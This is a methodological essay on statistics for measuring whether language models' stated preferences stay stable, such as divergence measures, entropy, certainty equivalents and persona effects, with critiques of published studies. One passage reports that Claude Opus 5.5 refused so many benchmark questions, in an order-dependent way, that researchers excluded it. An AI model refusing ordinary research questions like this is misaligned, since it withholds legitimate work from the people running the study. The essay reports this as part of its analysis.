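KL also adds no information to the counts in a significance test. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a permutation test that works with any measure of difference. The researcher pools the answers to two prompts, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the difference. After many repeats, the p-value is the proportion of random splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For the 9-of-11 example, the test with KL gives p = 0.18, the same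 as Fisher's test.

The second premise is also weaker than it appears from the two averages. Across the 23 questions, the mean gap between the models' KL scores is 0.273, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.72. Two questions account for most of that gap. Without them, GPT-4.1 averages 0.50 and Gemini 0.44.

### Zeros, smoothing and neutral answers

KL divergence is infinite if an option appears among the concrete answers but never among the general ones, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens often in small samples. If a model favours a principle 90% of the time, all 11 of its general answers will favour that principle in 31% of studies. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, adding a small constant to the shares. Gu and colleagues add 0.001 to the general shares only.

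They don't publish the counts behind each score, but many can be inferred by arithmetic. The score 1.723 appears once for each model, both times with an absolute deviation of 0.667. It fits a move from 100% of general answers to one third of concrete ones:

1/3 × log(0.333/1.001) + 2/3 × log(0.667/0.001) = 1.723

A constant of 0.01 would give a KL divergence of 1.06, and one of 0.0001 would give 2.39. The data provide no reason to prefer one constant to another. If an option was chosen in none of 11 general answers, its true rate could still be as high as 24% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and at that rate the KL divergence would be only 0.18.

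The highest KL score in the study is 3.000, which is log(1/0.001), the maximum the constant allows. GPT-4.1 received it on a reciprocity question with an absolute deviation of 0.900. This suggests that about nine in ten general answers favoured one principle, the rest were neutral, and every concrete answer favoured the other principle. Gemini reversed just as completely on one of the miscellaneous questions, with an absolute deviation of 0.909, but its KL score was only 1.037. That fits ten general answers for one principle, one for a second, and every concrete answer for the second. GPT-4.1's score is almost three times Gemini's because of a single general answer, which was apparently neutral for GPT-4.1 and favoured the opposing principle for Gemini.

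Neutral answers have this effect because the study counts them for neither principle. KL can sometimes reveal them. On one risk question, GPT-4.1's absolute deviation of 1.000 suggests that every concrete answer went against the general ones, but its KL score of 2.514 fits seven answers of which six were reversals and one was neutral. KL adds information here, but only about the model's answers.

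The formula also fails to give a true KL divergence when neutral answers are left out, because the remaining shares add up to less than one. Pinsker's inequality provides a check. For two distributions over two options, each adding up to one, the KL divergence is at least 2D² in natural logarithms, or about 0.87D² in base 10, where D is the absolute deviation. Gemini's entry for one risk question combines an absolute deviation of 0.312 with a KL score of 0.000, but the base 10 minimum for that deviation is 0.085. Two more of Gemini's entries fall below their minimum by smaller margins.

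An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's general answers divide 80% to 20% between two principles, and its concrete answers are 40% for each, with 20% neutral. The formula gives

0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2) = 0

although support for the first principle has halved. A copying error could also explain the published entry.

Like absolute deviation, KL divergence has a noise floor. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a KL score calculated from observed frequencies is a biased estimate of the true divergence. In the earlier example, where the rate stays at 80% across 11 general and five concrete answers, the average score is about 0.10 with a constant of 0.001. Gemini's means of 0.091 for equality and fairness and 0.117 for risk are close to what a model with no shift would get.

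### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem of zeros by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. If M = (P + Q)/2, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with M, the average of the two. M gives some probability to every option that appears in either distribution, so the formula never divides by zero. The result is the same whichever distribution comes first and, in base 2, ranges from 0 to 1 bit. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it instead of KL for these reasons when comparing a model's next-word probabilities with and without information about the user's identity.

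The move from 100% to one third has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.46 bits, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a constant. The invented example with neutral answers has a divergence of 0.17 bits if "neutral" counts as a third option, so the shift now registers.

A measure like this is most useful when there are many options. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, told nine open-weight models about a traveller, listed 300 American airports, and asked for the probability of each destination. In their main experiments, on Llama models, changing the traveller's age moved the distribution by an average of 0.33, and adding a description of the traveller moved it by 0.13. Switching between sizes of Llama moved it by 0.36 to 0.50. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt's wording, but they accept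 that the difference between their two largest models is not clearly greater than the effect of age.

They also ran identical prompts up to 20 times. Pairs of runs differed by 0.08 to 0.19 on average, depending on the batch, so an effect of 0.13 is hard to distinguish from resampling noise unless each side of the comparison is averaged over many runs. Most of this noise was in the unlikely destinations, while the five most likely were fairly stable. Part of that contrast is an artefact of rescaling, which magnifies fluctuations in small probabilities. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they draw no conclusion about a specific internal mechanism.

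Researchers can measure how much divergence sampling alone would produce. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with human ones, does this by redrawing its human respondents 1,000 times at the size of the model's sample. Another useful baseline is the divergence between a model's predictions for differently worded versions of one question. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) averages this divergence over all pairs of wordings and reports that models without special training for the task gave substantially different predictions when the wording changed.

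### Wasserstein distance for ordered answers

Neither KL nor Jensen-Shannon divergence accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount", the next step down, and another always answers "not at all". Both models have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 1 bit and an infinite KL divergence from the human answers, even though the first model's answers are closer on the scale.

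Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this example to argue for the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the probability moved times the number of steps it travels. If F_P(k) and F_Q(k) are the shares of answers at or below step k, then

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

The first model's distance is 1 and the second's is 3. Santurkar and colleagues divided the distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, which gives the models scores of 0.67 and 0. They applied this measure to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. The models' answers matched the public's about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

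With only two options, the Wasserstein distance and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the options' shares) both equal the absolute deviation. With three or more options, they can differ. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) defines both for its survey simulations because total variation treats every misplaced answer alike, while the Wasserstein distance penalises distant misses more.

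The distance between two answer distributions doesn't show which way they differ. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions were 0.67 steps from the real distribution and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 0.56. The distances are similar, but GPT-5.4-mini's predictions made the public look too trusting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's made it look too sceptical.

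A distance between two distributions also does not show who gave which answer. When Huang and Lee rewrote the prompts as formal survey records, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions of confidence in federal oversight agreed slightly better with individual respondents, by a measure that penalises large misses more, but the overall distribution became less accurate. The agreement improved because the predictions were more spread out, even though their average squared error rose slightly. These models were predicting other people's opinions, but a distance can fail to detect flips in a model's own answers for the same reason.

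A scale with more than two answers can show where the probability goes when a model becomes less confident in its answer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They recorded the probability of each of the seven answers, then presented the dilemma again with a reminder of the model's answer and an argument for a different position. When that position was two points from the original answer, 80% of the probability that Qwen-3.7-Max's original answer lost went to exactly that position. When it was four or more points away, all eight models still lost confidence in their original answer, but almost no probability went to the position in the argument. The average answer moved only 7% to 24% of the way there, compared with 30% to 50% for positions one or two points away. In a forced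 choice between two options, such a partial move could look like a complete reversal or no change.

### Entropy and the source of inconsistency

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log P(i)

An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split has 0.72 bits, and a unanimous answer has zero. A model that splits 80–20 on one prompt and 20–80 on another has the same entropy on both, so entropy alone can't measure the gap between prompts. Combined with Jensen-Shannon divergence, it can separate inconsistency within a prompt from inconsistency between prompts.

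Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, wrote each of 1,367 moral scenarios in six ways, using three templates and both orders of the two actions. They sampled five or ten answers to each version from 28 models and calculated two numbers. One is the average entropy within a version, which measures uncertainty. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between all six versions, which measures sensitivity to wording. The two add up to the entropy of the pooled answers:

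entropy of pooled answers = average entropy within versions + divergence between versions

This is useful in the railway example, where the coin-tosser and the first-option picker both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit when each order appears equally often. All of the coin-tosser's entropy comes from within versions, while all of the first-option picker's comes from differences between versions.

Scherrer and colleagues found that in scenarios where one action was clearly better, three small OpenAI models, including text-ada-001, were confident about each version of a question but changed their answer between versions. The smallest models from Google and BigScience divided their answers in similar proportions for every version but were uncertain each time. In ambiguous scenarios most models were uncertain, but some of the larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences in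 most cases. All these models are now several generations old, which dates the results more than the method.

The split is biased in small samples because entropy estimates are too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) puts the error at about (r − 1)/2n in natural logarithms, where r is the number of possible answers and n is the number of samples. For example, five tosses of a fair coin give an average estimated entropy of 0.83 bits instead of 1. Some of the uncertainty within each version is therefore counted as sensitivity to wording.

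Later studies use entropy as a baseline. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measures it before any user pushes back, to separate models that defer to the user from models that were unsure to begin with. van Nuenen and Sachdeva used it to predict which moral verdicts would flip after an edit. They sampled 15 verdicts on each of 200 dilemmas, used the first as the reference, and calculated the entropy of the other 14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy correlated with the flip rate at 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The predicted probability of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. Entropy therefore helps to identify answers that are more likely to change, although some low-entropy answers also changed after an edit.

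### Separate scores for separate scenarios

The same decomposition could make KL divergence more informative about preferences. Gu and colleagues pool the concrete answers to each general question before they calculate a score. If a researcher instead repeats every concrete prompt many times and scores each one separately, then

average KL per scenario = KL of pooled answers + divergence between scenarios

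In the 9-of-11 example, half of the concrete answers favour paying by contribution. One possible model splits evenly on each of the ten scenarios, while another always gives one answer on five scenarios and the other answer on the remaining five. The pooled KL score is 0.113 for both models, but the average score per scenario is 0.113 for the first and 0.414 for the second. The difference of 0.301 is 1 bit in base-10 units.

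The first model has become indifferent or random in concrete cases, while the second responds to something in the scenarios. The second model may be applying a rule with a threshold, using a different ranking in each setting or reacting to irrelevant wording. The scores alone don't distinguish these explanations, but they show which scenarios to compare. If the five scenarios that go against the general answers are the five with the smallest differences in contribution, a threshold rule is a good hypothesis to test on new cases.

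With too few repeats, this comparison can show divergence where there is none. If a model answers all ten scenarios by tossing a coin, the apparent divergence between them averages about 0.05 in base-10 units with five answers per scenario and about 0.01 with 20. More repeats reduce only this kind of error. A confidence interval for how the model would behave in other scenarios has to come from resampling whole scenarios. With ten scenarios, that interval will usually be wide, however many times the researcher repeats each one.

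## Changes to a prompt that should not change the answer

A claim that a model's preference is stable means little unless the researcher specifies which changes to the prompt left the preference the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited moral dilemmas and found that in 37.9% of them, verdicts stayed the same after small edits but flipped when the dilemma was retold from a different point of view. A study that made only small edits would have counted all of these verdicts as stable.

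A claim that a model's preference is stable needs a stated list of the prompt changes that should not affect the answer. It is best to fix this list before collecting any answers, because anyone who tries enough wordings will find a few that give the desired result.

Deciding which changes to a prompt should not change the answer takes judgement. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models in several wordings. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of its replies to "Should I pull the lever?" (most of the rest were refusals or gave no clear answer), but in 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. Himmelreich treats the wordings as attempts to measure one disposition, but they are not quite equivalent, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini called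 it permissible to push a person off a footbridge to save five in 92% of its replies and said that the user should do so in at most 7%, but these answers are consistent with each other.

Consistent answers across wordings can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini said yes to almost every version of the trolley question, including one that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". Without that version, its answers would have looked consistently utilitarian. A good set of wordings therefore includes at least one that should reverse the answer.

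### Repeatability and agreement between forms

Psychologists distinguish test-retest reliability, which is whether the same test gives the same result twice, from parallel-forms reliability, which is whether two versions of a test agree. The counterparts for a language model are repeatability, which is whether the same prompt gets the same answer again, and agreement between equivalent prompts. A model can have either one without the other. The first-option picker in the railway example gives the same answer every time a prompt is repeated, but reverses it when the options swap places. The coin-tosser chooses "wait" half the time under every wording, but its answer varies unpredictably when the same prompt is repeated.

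Poor repeatability also limits how closely two wordings can appear to agree. If r_A and r_B are the correlations of each version with a repeat of itself, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_A × r_B)

Suppose two questionnaires each correlate at 0.6 with their own repeats and at 0.45 with each other. The underlying correlation is then 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, so most of the apparent disagreement is noise.

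Two versions of a prompt can produce highly correlated answers and still lead to different conclusions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official wording of a 62-item political questionnaire with a paraphrase, in English, Spanish and French. Correlations between answers to the two wordings ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. But a 2.125-point difference between languages in GPT-3.5's economic score disappeared with the paraphrase. Moving all the answers by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, and many small changes can add up to a large one in the total score.

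Repeatability also depends on when the prompt is repeated. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt 1,000 times on 5 March 2026 and 100 times nine days later. The share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although the model version and settings were the same. Sampling error would very rarely produce a gap that large. The rates were steady within each session, so repeating the prompt on a single day would not have revealed the change. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters or other software that OpenAI runs around the model.

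### A gamble on 20 tokens

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability and agreement separately, with an unusually large set of perturbations. Its basic question offers a choice between a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing, with equal chances, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens are an invented currency, not units of text. The researchers presented each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times.

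The *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. If x is the sure amount, the researchers fit the curve

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

and the certainty equivalent is −β₀/β₁. For example, β₀ = −16 and β₁ = 2 give a certainty equivalent of 8. This model takes the sure option 12% of the time at 7 tokens and 88% of the time at 9. It is risk-averse, because it will give up a gamble worth 10 tokens on average for 8 certain ones.

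A risk-neutral model compares only the averages, so the two options tie at 10 sure tokens. If it always takes the sure tokens in a tie, it switches between 9 and 10, and the fitted value is about 9.5. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

Some of the paper's perturbations change only how the model answers. They vary the reply format, the order of the two options, whether the 11 amounts appear together or in separate prompts, and whether the prompt asks for reasoning first. Others rewrite the text. The paper reports 37 structural variants, although its appendix lists 31, including the original. The structural variants keep the information but change the style, for instance by putting the question in legal language or stating the odds as "5 in 10 times". The 31 semantic variants, again including the original, add a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My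 poker group will see your answer".

Not all the added sentences are irrelevant. One says the tokens convert to compute credits for the model, which would matter to anyone who wanted compute. Elsewhere, the researchers use a very similar change, linking tokens to extra processor cores, to test *consistency*, their term for steadiness across larger changes, which might justify a different choice. A model that reacts to the compute sentence therefore gets a worse stability score, even though its reaction may be reasonable.

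### The scores of older and newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes, only on changes in how the models had to answer. Newer and larger models were generally steadier, both across repeats and across versions of the prompt, but the researchers can't explain some exceptions, such as the small GPT-5.4 models. The full-size models also moved towards risk neutrality, from a certainty equivalent of 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less consistently. The nano model fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 at GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02, about what a risk-neutral model that split ties evenly would score, though the researchers call it risk-seeking on the basis of that value.

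Four newer models were also tested on the structural and semantic variants. All the scores below are in tokens. The repeatability score is a standard deviation, and the others are ranges (the highest certainty equivalent minus the lowest). A higher score means a less stable model.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
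| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but these figures show the opposite. The wording is probably a slip, because the same paragraph reports near-zero instability for the other three models.

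Sampling error is too small to explain Opus 5's scores. The repeatability score is the standard error of the certainty equivalent multiplied by the square root of the number of repeats, so with 50 repeats the standard error is about 0.04 tokens. Changing the order of the options moved the certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens. That is about one step on the scale of sure amounts, enough to change the model's choice at perhaps one amount out of 11.

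A zero shows that the model switched in the same one-token gap under most or all of the versions that count towards the score. The rows for structural and semantic variants leave out the most variable fifth of the results, so a zero there doesn't rule out a large shift under a few wordings. And because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, the method can't detect a switching point that moves from 9.2 to 9.8.

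### Why the newer models are steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they calculate the gamble's expected value and take the gamble if that exceeds the sure amount. This calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. As evidence, the researchers note that the older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt showed all the sure amounts together or the models wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

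Their later results complicate this account. They also gave models 13 realistic vignettes in which, for example, a health official chooses between treatments or a pension manager between funds. Two other language models coded 13,538 replies in which models had chosen the option with the lower expected value. The coding covered an older and a newer model from each of seven families. All but three of those models stated an expected value in at least 93% of such replies, and the value was rarely wrong. Several of the older models calculated the expected value, then gave details of the scenario as reasons to choose against it. Newer models more often relied on the calculation alone. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. As the researchers acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how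 it actually decides, so these results are evidence of what the replies discuss more than of what caused them.

Models can also give stable answers when they follow a rule other than maximising expected value. In three vignettes, falling below a threshold triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models' choices were far from risk-neutral, yet the certainty equivalent moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the lowest and highest amounts when the wording changed. In three others, a low result meant only less revenue or fewer trips, and the certainty equivalent moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is steady when the scenario lets it settle on one rule. Six purpose-built vignettes are thin evidence for this, and in some of them most of the movement came from adding a sentence that told the model what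 to maximise, which is a relevant change to the prompt.

If a preference is a pattern in choices, a formula that predicts new choices counts as one, however simple it is. The railway's rule-follower only adds up minutes, yet it has the clearest preference of the four respondents. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the stability of a model that calculates may be an artefact of the algorithm, with no deep attitude to risk behind it, but such a model can still have a preference in this sense.

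We can't tell from the token gamble what that preference is about, because a model that wanted as many tokens as possible would give the same answers as one that treated the prompt as an arithmetic exercise with an obvious solution. To separate the two, a researcher has to test whether the model still follows the rule when the numbers stand for something other than tokens.

### The same models with other stakes

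The rule only partly holds when the stakes are large sums of money. In this test, the gamble pays either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranges from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 5% less at $10 and about 15% less at $10 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 10% less and 24% less. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value at all stakes. Faulty arithmetic can't explain the growing risk aversion, because the prompt states the expected value.

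This shift doesn't require a change of preference. Suppose someone with $100,000 values money by the logarithm of her total wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. She will be almost exactly risk-neutral about a gamble on $5 or $15. For $50,000 or $150,000, her certainty equivalent is

√(150,000 × 250,000) − 100,000 ≈ $93,600

or about 6% below the expected value of $100,000. For $5 million or $15 million, the discount is 13%. One fixed utility function thus produces neutrality at small stakes and caution at large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues don't try to separate attitudes to risk from the declining value of extra money, so their results leave this explanation open. They do warn that a test with small sums is a poor guide to how a model will handle large ones.

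Some models' choices also depended on who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human, while Kimi K3's fell from 9.60 to 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 whether it chose for itself, a human or another AI. Linking the tokens to money, extra processor cores or stronger steering of later responses towards helpfulness made most models more cautious. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a statistically significant shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. None of these links changed GPT-5.6 Sol's choices.

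To isolate the effect of a story, the researchers compared each model's choices in each setting with its choices in gambles that had the same numbers but no story. Across 21 settings, a mixture of vignettes and token games, the context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It shifted the choices of their successors, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in only one, the pension investment, where both became more cautious. So the expected-value rule extends beyond tokens to quantities as different as crop yields and years of life, but it is not universal. A stability score from the token game would not have predicted the pension result.

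Claude Opus 5 moved towards caution in nine of the 13 vignettes, though "caution" may be the wrong word for one of them. In that vignette, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45. It explained that it doesn't value independent decision-making for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If the model means this, more autonomy is not a better outcome for it, and its choice reflects a preference about autonomy rather than a dislike of risk. Researchers who use the certainty equivalent assume they know which outcomes the model likes.

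Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Its refusals also depended on the order of the options. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

### Survey answers and hiring decisions

A model can calculate the answer to a gamble over tokens, but not to a question about the importance of religion. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to questions like the one about religion are too unstable to show which culture's values the models share. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

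Researchers took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the four answers or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. All five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of human answers across 15 countries. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 could come from moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. The researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs, so sampling noise can explain little of the shift.

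This is strong evidence against treating a model's answers from a single run of such a survey as a measure of its values. However, the comparison with countries makes the shifts sound larger than they are. National averages are close together because each one combines many people who disagree, and a person who changed an answer by a single step would also move more than 0.114 on that question.

In their other main experiment, on hiring, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term tones by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same request had almost no effect (0.015) on the preference between letters that accept hierarchy and letters that reject it. Changing the rating scale between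 four, five and six points never had an effect above 0.09.

Whether all of this counts as instability again depends on which perturbations are included. A person who has to give reasons may think harder and reach a better judgement, so asking for reasons is not clearly an irrelevant change. Khan and colleagues also told the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and they argue that these roles shouldn't change its view of a letter's quality. Other researchers would call this a change of task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), 10% of the comparisons changed significantly when the prompt was reworded, and 37% did when the deployment context changed.

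Khan and colleagues accept that stability may hold in particular circumstances, and they don't take their results to show that cultural evaluations are invalid in principle. The models they tested are also older than the most stable ones in Mikaelson and colleagues. Asking the newer models the 180 survey questions would show how much of the difference in results comes from the models' age and how much from the type of question.

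### Sensitivity created by scoring

Some reported instability comes from the researcher's scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 when the score depended on the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28. It fell to 0.005 when the model wrote a reply and another language model judged whether the reply matched the correct answer. (The paper says the accuracy still varied by 0.17. Twelve values that far apart must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the intended figure may be 0.017.)

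Model rankings also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open-weight models. The judge made little difference where the original scoring already recognised equivalent answers, as it did for mathematics problems.

This is a good reason to read a sample of the replies before concluding that a model has changed its mind. The study tells us less about preferences, because each of its questions has a right answer that the judge can look up. As with compressed models, accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change, and a test of whether a model prefers option A depends on the individual answers. Human annotators checked 300 questions (50 from each benchmark) and found that the model answered 27% of them correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others. On the hardest science questions,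 the share was 48%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly found that overall accuracy stayed fairly stable under paraphrase while individual answers changed considerably.

### Values under role-play

Another form of instability is a model losing the character it has been told to play. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a standard questionnaire about ten values after short conversations on unrelated topics, such as chess or grammar. In some runs, the model played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real people.

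Two measures of stability come from personality research. *Rank-order stability* is the correlation between two orderings of the same people on one value. It is high if Gandalf cares more about tradition than Frodo does, whether the conversation is about chess or grammar. *Ipsative stability* is the correlation between two orderings of one individual's values. It is high if Gandalf always puts benevolence above power.

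The steadiest model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. In human studies, it was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The models were less stable even though the humans had years to change and the models had only switched topics. When Mixtral played no character, its ipsative stability was 0.84, higher than in either human study, but Kovač and colleagues rightly don't claim human-level stability, because the comparison is uneven.

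As conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while its ipsative stability barely changed. The characters' values had become so similar that small fluctuations were enough to reorder the characters, although each one's own priorities stayed much the same. These models are now old, but the result shows that the same answers can look stable on one measure and unstable on the other.

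Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found a similar pull towards a default. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 random personas that specified details such as age, religion, job and country. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question still fell on a single option out of six. The researchers measured this concentration with an inertia index,

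I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. The index is 0 if all six options are equally common and 1 if every persona gives the same answer. It averaged 0.50 for questions about fairness and 0.46 for harm, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. At 0.50, the answers are only a little more spread out than an even split between two options.

The models also ordered values similarly with and without personas, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Lee and colleagues report correlations of about 0.99 between three separate sets of 200 personas. This shows that 200 personas are enough for a precise average, but individual personas may still differ widely.

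Their check on item order is weaker than they suggest. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the original and randomised orders and conclude that order doesn't explain the inertia. But the five average scores in their table correlate at only 0.49, which, with so few points, is compatible with a true correlation of zero. Harm fell from 0.60 to 0.14, and purity replaced it as the highest score.

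A persona differs from an ordinary perturbation because it tells the model to answer as someone else. If the answer stays the same, the model may be portraying the persona poorly, it may have a firm preference, or the persona may call for the same answer. Khan and colleagues found signs of poor portrayal when they asked models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other, and 1.94 times as far with an optimised prompt.

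The models' answers about harm may change little across personas partly because the models are portraying the personas accurately. People of most ages, jobs and religions would presumably agree with one of the items, that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Religion did affect answers about tradition, as one would expect. In three models, the average score for tradition rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones, while concern for the welfare of all people changed much less. To tell whether a model is resisting a persona or playing it well, a researcher would need answers to the same items from real people who match the personas.

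## Neutral answers and refusals

A model asked to choose between two values, such as privacy and care, sometimes picks neither. Researchers usually drop these answers or word the question so that the model can hardly give them, and either decision can change the measured preference considerably.

### Reasons for not choosing

Suppose someone asks the railway respondents whether trains should wait for passengers from late connections, without saying how long the wait would be. A respondent who values both options equally is *indifferent*. The rule-follower would say "it depends", because it waits four minutes but not eight. An employee with orders not to discuss policy would refuse to answer, even if they had a firm view. Another respondent might reply with a copy of the timetable, which nobody can score.

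The rule-follower has a precise preference and the employee may have a strong one, but we can't infer any preference from the timetable. If the question permits only "wait" or "leave", researchers must record each of these replies as one of the two or drop it from the data.

Indifference is also easy to confuse with being unable to rank the options. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the lawyer's salary rises slightly. If they had valued the two careers equally, the rise would have made them prefer law. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing a choice between options like these can make a fully rational chooser look less than rational.

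Buchanan and Foster measure one part of the problem with a completeness index, the total probability that a model assigns to the answer letters it was offered. A model that gives A and B 50% each has an index of 1. A model that gives them 30% each, and the other 40% to words that were not offered, has an index of 0.6. Among valid answers, both models choose A half the time. The index measures how often a model answers outside the offered options, but it doesn't distinguish between refusals, qualified answers and rambling.

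Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* that when language models choose for a user who has no preference, their answers don't average out as coin tosses would. Five open-weight models made choices for a described user in 477 test scenarios. In some, the description said the user had no preference about colour, and the researchers changed only the user's attitude to risk. Changing a supposedly irrelevant trait like this moved the probability of an option by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. When the description gave a definite preference instead, the probability moved that far in at most 3.6% of scenarios. The models often reported correctly that the user was neutral, even as their choices shifted. As Ren and colleagues point out, a neutral user needn't pick each colour half the time, but the split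 shouldn't depend on an unrelated trait.

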